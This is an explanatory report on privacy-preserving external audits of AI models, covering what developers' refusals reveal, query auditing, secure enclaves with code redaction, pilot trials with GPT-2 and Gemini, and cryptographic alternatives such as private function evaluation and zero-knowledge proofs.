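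Congress's solution would not work for a privacy-preserving audit. An inspector general's staff are public officials who can receive secret records and face penalties for leaking them, so Congress could order the department to hand everything over. An AI auditor is not supposed to receive the model or the data, so someone has to check that the auditor's code won't reveal them. A law could set a deadline for that check, or let someone other than the developer decide whether an objection is valid.

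## What a refusal tells the auditor

An auditor can still learn something from a developer's refusal to allow a request. How much the auditor learns depends mainly on whether the developer had seen the answer when it refused.

Suppose a developer receives 100 audit requests, 20 of which would reveal a problem. The developer looks at each result before deciding whether to release it, as in OpenMined's 2023 tutorial, and blocks 60% of the results that show a problem and 10% of the others.

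| | Problem | No problem | Total | Share with a problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Blocked | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Released | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |

All 80 released results are accurate, but anyone who reads only those would think problems are half as common as they are. Each block has a 60% chance of hiding a problem.

Now suppose the developer decides before anyone runs the code and has no idea what the answer will be. If it blocks 10% of the requests, it will on average block 2 of the 20 that would reveal a problem and 8 of the other 80. Of the 90 released results, 18 show a problem, which matches the true rate of 20%. The rate among the blocked requests is also 20%, so the auditor learns nothing about the missing answer from a refusal.

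In general, the odds that a blocked request hides a problem are

odds before the refusal × (share of bad results blocked ÷ share of other results blocked).

In the table, the odds of a bad result start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The developer is six times as likely to block a bad result as a good one, so a refusal raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of 60%. A developer that blocked only 6% of bad results and 1% of good ones would hardly distort the public record, but each refusal would still raise the probability of a bad result to 60%.

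The auditor can't observe this ratio. The auditor sees only that the developer in the table released 80 results, 8 of them bad, and refused 20 requests. A developer whose audits find problems 10% of the time, and which blindly blocks 20% of requests, would produce the same numbers. To tell the two apart, someone has to examine the refused requests.

### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses an example to show what a buyer should conclude when a seller keeps quiet. The seller has closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples, and can't lie about the contents but can say as little as they like. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer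 should assume that the box is empty.

The same reasoning works for audits. Suppose five developers sell shortlisting models that favor younger applicants by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, and each can publish its audit result or withhold it. If they all withheld their results, customers would expect each model to have the average gap of 3 points. The developers with gaps of 1 and 2 would therefore benefit from publishing. The remaining three would then average 4 points, so the developer with a gap of 3 would publish too. That would raise the average to 4.5, so the developer with a gap of 4 would also publish. Only the developer with a gap of 5 would withhold its result, and customers would know it was doing so because its gap was the largest.

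In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts to report about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavorable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters.

Both proofs depend on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can check what is disclosed. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." An auditor at least knows when a developer has refused the auditor's request. The public usually doesn't know, so it can't treat the refusal as bad news.

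Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, say, three of ten. The salesman reports the best three, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. Someone who sees three favorable audits of a model can draw the same inference about the rest only if they know that there were ten audits in total.

Grossman's argument about labels applies when a developer makes a result vaguer. If the auditor asks for the size of the age gap and the developer agrees to release only that it is under five points, a sceptical reader should assume the gap is barely under five. This inference fails if the developer gives every auditor only a pass or fail, because then the developer didn't choose the vaguer answer to suit this result.

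### Innocent reasons for silence

In practice, companies often keep quiet and customers do not assume the worst. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation in this line of work is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. A developer under audit can benefit from similar doubt if some requests really would expose secrets, because the auditor may not know whether a refusal protects a secret or hides a problem.

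Suppose there are now 100 developers, 20 with each size of gap, and that a fifth of each group has a genuine privacy reason not to publish. These 20 developers stay silent, and their average gap is 3 points. The other 16 developers with a gap of 5 can hide among them, and so can the other 16 with a gap of 4. The average gap among the silent developers is then

(20 × 3 + 16 × 4 + 16 × 5) ÷ 52 = 3.9 points.

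A developer with a gap of 4 looks slightly better if it stays silent, while one with a gap of 3 still looks better if it publishes. Customers should therefore think worse of a silent developer, but 20 of the 52 silent developers are only protecting private data. If half of all developers had a genuine privacy reason, the average gap among the silent ones would be only 3.4, so hiding a large gap would help a developer even more.

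When a developer refuses on privacy grounds, the auditor should ask whether the privacy risk depends on the result. A program that returns the average for a group of three nurses endangers their privacy whether or not the model treats them fairly. If that is the developer's real reason, the auditor learns nothing about the age gap from the refusal. The auditor can test the explanation by adding a minimum group size and submitting the program again. If the developer then raises a different objection, the auditor has more reason to be suspicious.

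Trade secrets are a harder case because the audit's result may itself be the secret. If a developer's training data contains none of a publisher's books, the developer has little to lose from a search for them, so a refusal is some evidence that the data contains at least one.

Dye defines information as proprietary if disclosing it could alter the company's future earnings. A finding that a model discriminates against older nurses would qualify, since hospitals might stop buying the model. If developers could withhold everything that was commercially sensitive in this sense, they could withhold the most damaging findings. A workable exception would cover facts that a competitor could use, such as details of the model's design, but not facts that would merely put customers off.

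### Refusals that expose the developer's secrets

When a developer refuses an auditor's request in order to protect a secret, the refusal itself can reveal the secret. Computer scientists discovered this problem in databases that answer statistical questions about confidential records. Software in these databases checks each question and refuses it if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose a record. Researchers call this software the "auditor," although in an AI audit the developer would play its role.

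Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable Auditing*, studied questions about the largest value in a group. Suppose three hospital groups use the shortlisting model, and the developer treats the age gap at each one, x1, x2 and x3, as confidential. The auditor asks for the largest of the three and learns that

max(x1, x2, x3) = 9.

The auditor doesn't know which hospital group has the gap of 9 points, so they ask for max(x1, x2). If this is also 9, they still can't tell whether the first or second group has that gap. If it is lower, x3 must be 9. A developer that refuses only when the answer would expose a client will refuse only if the maximum is below 9. The auditor can then infer from the refusal that x3 = 9, which the developer wanted to hide.

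An attacker could do this on a large scale. If the attacker divided 3,000 different values, in random order, into 1,000 groups of three, the third value would be the largest in about a third of the groups, so the attacker would learn about 333 exact values. Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, warns that attackers could use some earlier systems of this kind to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

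One refusal can even expose several records. In an example from Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing*, the asker learns that three numbers add up to 15, and the software then refuses to reveal the largest. If the largest were more than 5, the software could safely have answered, because the asker wouldn't know which of the three it was. The asker can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

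A later answer can also make a refusal more revealing. In another of Shmatikov's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the software must not let anyone learn any number to within 1. The software refuses to add the first two numbers, so the asker knows that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50.

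### Deciding without looking at the data

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed that the software should base each decision to answer or refuse only on the questions so far and the answers it has already given. The asker has the same information and could simulate the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. They call this simulatable auditing. In the hospital example, the software would refuse max(x1, x2) whatever the real gaps were, because for some gaps consistent with the first answer, answering would expose x3.

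This means refusing many harmless questions. If each hospital group is equally likely to have the largest gap, answering would expose x3 only one time in three, so two in three refusals are unnecessary.

A rule against any question that might expose someone is far more restrictive for yes-or-no data. Shmatikov points out that a total can always reveal that every answer in the group was yes. The rule would therefore forbid the developer to release even the number of nurses its model shortlisted.

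Researchers have looked for less wasteful rules. Kenthapadi's thesis describes a probabilistic notion of compromise alongside the original one. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes software that works out what each refusal reveals and allows for it in later decisions. It handles questions about sums, maximums and minimums, among others. With differential privacy, the software doesn't have to pick out the dangerous questions.

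An employee who reads an audit result and then refuses to release it leaks information about the result, just as the early database software did. A developer that reviews the code and decides before running it protects both its own secrets and the integrity of the audit.

When a developer refuses to run a program, it should give a reason based on the code, such as that the nursing program has no minimum group size. The auditor then knows what to fix but learns nothing about the data. If the developer instead says that the program would return figures for fewer than ten people, the auditor learns the approximate size of the group.

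### How a strategic developer could get around the rules

A developer that must decide before the run can't read the results to choose which ones to block, but it may be able to predict them. Suppose its internal tests flag 60% of the requests that would find a problem and 10% of the others. By blocking the flagged requests, it could produce the same distorted record as in the first table. If the tests instead flagged 30% of the requests that would find a problem and 20% of the others, it would block 22 requests, and 14 of the 78 released results, or 18%, would show a problem. Requiring an early decision therefore works best for questions that the developer hasn't already investigated.

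The developer could also cheat by running the program privately, then refusing it and pretending to have only read the code. The auditor would have no way of knowing, so the rule is hard to enforce unless the developer can't read the code or has too little time to run it.

A developer could approve a program, dislike the result, and claim that the program had crashed. The claim would be believable, since auditors in the Dailymotion and LinkedIn trials had trouble with code that had worked on mock data. A record of refusals should therefore include every approved request that returned nothing.

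The record should also include requests that the auditor withdrew or narrowed, and requests still pending when the audit ended. A developer that negotiates by email or Slack could talk an auditor out of a request without ever refusing it. The software could keep such requests on record by saving the original version of each one when the auditor submits it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies have a similar duty to give reasons to evaluators who work inside them. A company should provide any additional information these evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them the reason. A strategic developer would choose the reason that is hardest to check, so an auditor would learn little from a record full of references to "confidential information".

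Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors see the unredacted versions of published safety documents and confirm that the redactions are reasonable. An auditor can't check a refusal this way if the arrangement is meant to keep the underlying data from them, though a neutral arbiter could. Written reasons still make it harder for a developer to be inconsistent. If it accepted a rounded average in one audit and rejected one as a leak in the next, the auditor could ask what had changed.

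Publishing the counts limits how much a developer can hide. In the first table, readers would know that 8 of the 100 requests found a problem and that 20 went unanswered, so the total number of problems must be between 8 and 28. Without the number of refusals, they would have no upper limit.

The developer could try to make its refusals seem less suspicious by blocking harmless results too. The next table shows what happens if it blocks the same 12 bad results each time.

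| Harmless results blocked | Total refusals | Chance that a refusal hides a problem | Problem rate among released results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 100% | 9% |
| 8 | 20 | 60% | 10% |
| 28 | 40 | 30% | 13% |
| 48 | 60 | 20% | 20% |

The developer would have to block 60 of the 100 requests to make a refused request look no more suspicious than an average one. The released results would still show the true problem rate. The developer would have hidden 12 particular findings, which may be all it wanted, but it would have to explain 60 refusals.

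An easier way for a developer to lower its refusal rate is to add approvals. If it also approved 900 runs of a routine check, the rate would fall from 20% to 2%, but it would still be hiding the same 12 results. The published counts should therefore separate new questions from repeated ones. Auditors could also distort the counts by submitting reckless requests that any developer would reject. Publishing a short reason for each refusal after the audit would help readers allow for both tactics.

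Refusal counts are much less useful for a single audit with four requests and one refusal. Readers need to know which question went unanswered and how much it matters. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether a company's redactions affect their conclusions, and auditors could do the same for refused requests. Otherwise an audit may come close to "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them," a phrase that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes from Smith, McKenzie and Jones.

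According to the theory, developers with few refusals should publish their counts voluntarily, and the others should follow to avoid suspicion. There was little sign of this in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave all 12 companies it examined a score of 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The score covers only commitments in the companies' published frameworks, so it doesn't show that any company suppressed a report.

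A developer that published a low count of refusals would also have to convince people that the count was complete. PySyft could give the auditor a signed receipt for every request, and an outside body could compare the receipts with the developer's count. The developer could then leave out a refusal only if the auditor kept quiet, and an auditor who hoped to be invited back might do that. The software should therefore send a copy of each receipt directly to the outside body.

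## Hiding the auditor's code while limiting what it can do

Developers read audit code mainly because a harmful program could leak their secrets. If software could guarantee that a program could not leak them, developers would have much less reason to read it, and the auditor could keep the audit question private. OpenMined was building features for hiding code in early 2025, and Beers and Toner expected these features to allow more sophisticated research with less oversight from developers.

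### Approval by both sides

In OpenMined's 2023 tutorial, the developer can run the auditor's program on its own server and read the answer before approving anything. In a secure enclave, which neither side can look into, the program runs only after both sides have approved it.

Suppose the auditor in the nursing example tests the shortlisting model with 2,000 invented applications instead of searching the company's log. The company wants to protect the model's weights and its inference code, the software that uses the weights to produce answers. The auditor wants to protect the applications, because the company could train on them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure, which would work like this:

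1. The company gathers its weights and inference code, the auditor gathers the applications and the evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps with a cloud provider, and pays for it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running, and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a mock version of its model or test set.
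5. Each side uploads its private material and its code, and can redact parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both sides, as they chose when they submitted it.

The signed hash in step 3 means little unless the auditor knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want everything above the chip's own firmware to come from public source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone could then rebuild the software and compare hashes, and one honest person publishing a mismatch would expose a substitution. Each side also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in its signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The firmware is closed source, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD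 for it.

This procedure also gives the auditor a veto. The company's inference code handles the applications inside the enclave and could copy them out, so the auditor needs a chance to read and reject it. The auditor's veto is worth less than the company's, because the company can keep selling its model if the audit doesn't go ahead.

The company's veto becomes weaker, because the company has to decide before the run and can't replace the result with a number of its own. Without the applications, it also can't try the test first on its own computers. In an audit of the log, however, the company already has the log, so if it can read the code, it can run a private copy before it decides. To prevent this, the auditor has to hide the code as well as the data.

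### Redaction with an allowlist

Trask and colleagues explain the difficulty with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. With an enclave, both can simply read a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. This works because the program contains no secrets, but in an audit the code is sensitive too. The company's inference code reveals how its model works, and the auditor's code reveals what the auditor suspects.

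The proposed solution is to hide the program but not its building blocks. Programs are made of functions, which are made of smaller functions, down to basic operations such as adding two tables of numbers. The secret is which operations the program uses, in what order and on what data. Each side can therefore redact parts of its code if a tool, such as OpenMined's syft-restrict, confirms that the hidden parts call only operations on an allowlist. The list can include PyTorch's addition function, for example, but not a function that opens a network connection. If none of the permitted operations can send data out of the enclave, or write it somewhere from which other software would send it out, the hidden code can't do either by combining them.

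In simplified notation, a redacted version of the nursing program might look like this:

```python
# What the auditor uploads
def audit(model, applications):
    chosen = model.shortlist(applications)
    nurses = applications["job"] == "nursing"
    older = applications["age"] >= 55
    gap = chosen[nurses & ~older].mean() - chosen[nurses & older].mean()
    return gap <= 0.05

# What the company sees
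def audit(model, applications):
    chosen = model.shortlist(applications)
    # REDACTED: uses only select, compare, and, not, mean, subtract
    return ...  # one True or False
```

The company can see that the program queries the model for decisions and returns a single True or False. It also has the allowlist and the tool's confirmation that the hidden part complies with it, and it knows who the auditor is. It can't see the job, the age or the pass mark. If it thought the auditor might be investigating any of 20 subjects, this information wouldn't rule any of them out, and the auditor wouldn't have to use decoys.

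A short allowlist can hint at what the program does. From "mean" and "subtract", a reader could guess that this program compares two groups. A long standard list that every audit used would reveal less. If the auditor has published several studies of age discrimination, the auditor's name may reveal more than the code.

### What the allowlist leaves open

The auditor needs to know that the company's hidden code won't send the applications out of the enclave. The company needs a stronger guarantee, because the auditor will receive the output of its own hidden code. Trask and colleagues say that the allowlist for the auditor's code should therefore also exclude operations that leak intellectual property.

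That is harder to check, because an operation may be harmless on one input and harmful on another. Comparing two shortlisting rates reveals nothing confidential, but if the hidden code has access to the weights, it could use the same comparison to test whether the model's internal width is above 4,096. If the width is one of 128 plausible values, seven True or False answers would be enough to identify it, since 2^7 = 128, and the program would never need to access the network.

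The company could prevent this by giving the hidden part only the model's decisions, not the model itself. It would still need the usual limits on the size of the result, the number of runs and the running time. Running time also poses a smaller risk to the auditor, because whoever hosts the enclave can see how long the program runs, which could reveal roughly how many applications it contains.

Redaction also prevents the company from checking the program's purpose. If the two sides agreed on a test for age bias, the company can't tell whether the hidden lines test for gender bias instead. It would have to rely on a contract, or on someone else to read those lines. This is a real loss for an honest company, but redaction also removes an easy excuse that a dishonest company could use to reject the program.

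The company could still refuse to put an operation on the list. But if it banned calculating averages to stop an audit about older nurses, it would block almost every other audit too.

### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested joint approval in 2024, before redaction was available. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the setup. Anthropic and the institute each ran their own PySyft server, and a third copy ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL stood in for the institute's secret tests. Each side also supplied a mock version of its material.

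A researcher wrote the evaluation on the mock versions and submitted it with policies on how the enclave could use the real ones. Both organisations reviewed the code and the policies, then signed all the code that would run. A shared log let them verify every action. After the run, only the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

The pilot was designed to keep the weights and the test data private, but it hid neither side's code. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic had access to the code that fed the biology questions into the model. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

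Creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds, or 96% of the total, reaching agreement.

Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. That is consistent with the pilot's own, far more precise measurement of 71 seconds, so two hours is a loose upper limit on the computing time.

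At 28 minutes per request, an auditor could complete 17 rounds in an eight-hour day, whereas the auditor in the earlier example, with a four-day review, completed three in 15 working days. But the pilot's pace depended on everyone being on the call at once, and the program handled public material, so neither side had anything to lose. The 28 minutes also don't seem to include setting up the servers and opening the firewalls between them.

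The participants said the process showed them a lot of technical detail, and they would have liked something simpler, like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's interfaces, reports similar difficulties from interviews, workshops and tests. The designer built prototypes in which each party could read about a request, discuss it in a chat and vote for or against it. Even when the enclave worked as intended, people struggled to understand what it guaranteed and how it would enforce their rules. An employee who doesn't understand why a program is safe has good reason to delay approval, even at a company that wants the audit to succeed.

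### The 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

OpenMined learned from the 2024 pilot which security and usability features were still missing. The Google DeepMind trial of August 2026 then involved real secrets, and it had two auditors. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

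AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud. The enclave had an Intel processor and one H100 chip.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developer therefore learned the result from the auditor, whereas in OpenMined's 2023 tutorial the auditor gets it from the developer. Neither side published a score for Gemini. The enclave doesn't control publication, which depends on what the two sides agree.

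AVERI could also keep its grading method private, without redacting any code, by grading the responses itself. An auditor can do this whenever the developer will release the model's full answers. In the nursing example, the auditor could collect all 2,000 decisions and calculate the age gap on its own computers, and the company would never see the number 55. This wouldn't work for the log of real applications, because the company can't release the individual records. Redaction is most useful for audits like that one.

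### Where the 2026 trial fell short

Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." Keeping the prompts secret depended partly on trusting Google, because of weaknesses listed in a paper by Trask and colleagues. Half of the paper's 30 authors worked at Google, so the list is fairly convincing.

The first weakness, in redaction, was that the tool could not check all of the inference code. For that, Google would have had to run Gemini using only layers from open-source libraries, which the team decided was too much engineering for the project. Some proprietary code therefore remained that AVERI could not inspect and no allowlist covered. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap in its protection as the auditor. If that code had copied the prompts, AVERI might not have found out, though nobody has suggested that this happened.

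Another problem was that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, which showed which software the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but here the cloud provider was part of the company under audit. AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. In the 2024 pilot, Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the attestation services, so Anthropic had less control over the evidence than Google did in 2026.

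A developer that hosts the enclave can approve an audit and still stop it halfway, because whoever starts an enclave can also switch it off. The developer can't read the result first, so people could infer little about the result from a shutdown, and shutdowns wouldn't make the published results look better than the truth. But a developer could use them to waste the time of an auditor it disliked. Having the auditor host the enclave prevents this, but the auditor then has to pay for the hosting.

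Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits on one chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of chips as their next step. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an enclave test using GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. The think tank Pour Demain ran the test, and McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service. The test suggests that model size is a smaller obstacle than the Gemini trial might make it seem.

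Pour Demain's test also went beyond prompting, because its software copied out the model's internal activity. Ordinary use of GLM-5.1 ran 6.7% slower inside an enclave than outside one, and inspecting its internals ran 33.4% slower. Normally the computer records a long sequence of instructions for the graphics chip and replays it with a single command. With the inspection software, the computer has to send each instruction separately, and the enclave delays each one because it encrypts the traffic between the processor and the graphics chip. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that replaying the recorded instructions for every layer except the ones under inspection would recover some of the lost speed.

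An auditor who looks inside the model may also learn how it is built. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give auditors useful internal signals without giving them the weights, and a controlled way to take results out. But a layer's raw output usually contains one number per unit of the model's width, so a developer that wants to hide the width would have to release summaries instead.

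### People are now the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing as the main obstacle to double-blind evaluations, though they don't say how long either took. They put the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's measurements. In the 2024 pilot, reaching human agreement had already taken up 96% of the time.

Redaction gives reviewers fewer lines to read, but both sides have to agree on the allowlist and satisfy themselves that the checking tool works. If many developers and auditors shared one allowlist, this work would be spread over many audits. Trask and colleagues hope to eventually have standard checks that need almost no human effort.

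In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. They will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST intends the research to inform voluntary standards and best practices. A standard allowlist would be an obvious result, though the announcement doesn't mention one. A voluntary standard could speed up approval by willing developers, but it couldn't require any developer to approve an auditor's code.

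### A checker inside the enclave

Other techniques can hide more of the auditor's code than redaction does. DEFLECTION, a system that Liu, Wang and colleagues present in *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, hides all of it. In one of their examples, a drug company wants to run a secret algorithm on a hospital's patient records. The hospital corresponds to an AI developer with a private log, and the drug company corresponds to the auditor.

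The owner of the secret program compiles it with software that inserts a safety check before each risky operation. For example, before the program writes to memory, a check confirms that the address lies inside the enclave. The owner then sends the compiled program to the enclave, where a public program called the checker follows every path the code could take and rejects the program if any safety check is missing. Both sides can read the checker, which has only about 2,000 lines, and use attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it.

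The checks slowed programs by about 20% on average, or about 10% without the protection against covert signals, such as leaks through patterns of memory use. The main drawback for AI audits is the hardware's limited memory. Liu and colleagues built DEFLECTION for Intel's SGX enclaves, which reserve only 128 or 256 megabytes of protected memory. That may be enough to compute statistics on a log, but it is far too little to run a large language model.

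The data owner also receives a hash of the secret program. If an auditor uses a well-known program and changes only the job and the age, a developer could compile each likely version, calculate its hash and look for a match. The auditor could prevent this by adding random data to the program before compiling it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) drops the developer's review. The auditor and a regulator agree on the code and the test data, and the developer uploads only its encrypted model. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox and publishes one overall result, along with signed hashes of the model, the code and the data. When customers later use the model in an enclave, they can check that its hash matches that of the audited model. The developer has to rely on the sandbox, the small output and the regulator's judgment.

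Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of this 48-fold difference came from not using a graphics chip, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The newer tests on H100 and H200 graphics chips avoided most of the expense.

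### Private function evaluation

Private function evaluation is a cryptographic way to hide a program without special hardware. One side has a secret function f, the other has secret data x, and they compute f(x) together without showing each other f or x. According to *Raziel* (2018), the side with the data learns only the function's size and its number of inputs and outputs.

The usual method turns the secret program into data. A computer circuit is made of gates, and a simple gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so a list of four answers describes the gate completely, and there are 2^4 = 16 such lists. The two sides can build a universal gate that looks up its answer in a list the auditor secretly supplies. A universal circuit does this for a whole program and also hides the connections between the gates. The two sides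 then run the universal circuit with a protocol that keeps each side's inputs secret, including the auditor's program.

Hiding the connections makes the circuit much bigger. *TETRIS* (2024) gives the size of a universal circuit as proportional to n log n for a program with n gates. For a million gates, log2(n) is about 20, so the universal circuit has at least about 20 million gates. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) names the size of these circuits as the method's main source of inefficiency. Another protocol scales only linearly with n, but it is secure only if both sides follow the rules.

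Even without hiding the program, secure joint computation is expensive for AI. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training a small eight-layer image model this way, when the participants might cheat, could require the computers to exchange up to 5 petabytes of data, costing $450,000 in network fees. An audit needs much less computing than training, so counting older nurses in a log might be practical, but running a leading language model this way would not be.

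Private function evaluation also gives the developer very little protection against a harmful query. The auditor's secret function could return the first record in the log. The developer can limit the number of output bits, but has no allowlist or checker to determine what those bits might contain.

### Proving the answer without hiding the question

Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's secrets and let the auditor check the answer, but they don't hide the audit code from the developer. In ZKAUDIT, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights, which keep them secret and prevent the developer from changing them later. The auditor then sends the developer a function. The developer runs it on the committed data and weights, and publishes the answer with a mathematical proof that it did so.

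ZKAUDIT would prevent the developer from submitting a false number without requiring anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. But the developer sees the auditor's entire question, and the auditor sees the model's architecture. The proof also can't show that the data was complete before the developer sealed it.

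*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The auditor chooses the metric and the acceptable range, and the developer commits to its weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer sees them too late to change the model, although it knows the metric and the acceptable range from the beginning.

Generating a proof for the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check a proof in under half a second. If each of the 2,000 applications in the nursing test needed its own 131-second proof, one computer would take about three days to produce them all.

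The developer has now seen the test texts, so the auditor can't keep them secret for the next audit. The developer also calculates the score before it sends the proof, so it can send nothing after seeing the score. By the reasoning about informative refusals, an auditor should be much more suspicious when a proof is missing than when a developer refuses a redacted program it has never run.

The table compares what each technique reveals and what it costs.

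| Technique | What the developer sees of the audit | What the auditor sees besides the result | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, all code visible | All the code | The model's architecture | Under 5% more computing |
| Enclave with redaction | Unredacted code and the allowlist | Unredacted inference code | Under 5% more computing, plus agreeing on the list |
| DEFLECTION | A hash and the rules the code obeys | Nothing | About 20% slower |
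| Private function evaluation | The function's size, inputs and outputs | Nothing | A circuit that grows as n log n |
| Zero-knowledge audit | The metric and the test texts | The model's architecture | 131 seconds per proof for 13 billion weights |

For audits of large models, the enclave with redaction is the most practical of these, because it runs at almost normal speed and can hide the parts of the code that would reveal the question. However, it requires trusting the chip manufacturer and whoever runs the attestation. Zero-knowledge proofs suit an auditor who doesn't mind revealing the question but suspects the developer will falsify the answer.

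### What remains of the developer's veto

Redaction makes it much harder for a developer to pick out damaging questions. Even if its internal tests predict which questions would reveal a problem, it can't identify them when a question about nurses looks the same as one about teachers. The results it lets through will then show the true rate of problems. The developer can still block audits at random or turn away auditors known for finding problems.

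The developer can also refuse all redacted code. This may be the most likely response from a developer that worries about scope, and no tool can prevent it. But the developer would have to defend a general rule rather than an objection to one program, and explain what it feared from code that can't send anything out.

The developer still decides whether to take part and which model or log to upload. A contract can also give the developer a say over what the auditor publishes, even if only the auditor can decrypt the results.

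The developer keeps its full power to delay the audit. The seven steps set no deadline for approval, and the enclave stays idle until it has both approvals. The 2024 pilot finished in 28 minutes because everyone had joined the call.

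## Giving the decision to a neutral arbiter

A developer that rules on requests to audit its own product has a conflict of interest. One remedy is to have a neutral arbiter rule on them instead. The arbiter could read the auditor's code in the developer's place, hear appeals against refusals, or only check that the developer's stated reason for refusing is true.

### What an arbiter could do

The auditor gets the most privacy if the arbiter reads the code and the developer never sees it. In the nursing audit, the developer would know that someone wanted to run a program on its log of job applications, but not that the program compares older and younger nurses. The developer might still learn the result, depending on the contract.

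The arbiter has to catch everything the developer would have caught, such as a program that returns the model's internal width disguised as a score. To do this, the arbiter must be able to check machine-learning code for leaks and know which facts about the model are secret. If the arbiter misses a leak, the developer loses the secret. A contract could make the arbiter pay compensation, but few universities or nonprofits could afford to pay what a leading model's design is worth.

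If the arbiter only hears appeals, the developer reads every request first and learns the auditor's question whatever the arbiter decides. The developer also still suffers from any leak, and would be especially angry about one it had warned of. But the arbiter needs less knowledge of the model, because the two sides point to the disputed lines and argue about them, and it has less work to do. At two hours per request, reading 100 requests takes 200 hours, while hearing appeals against 20 refusals takes 40.

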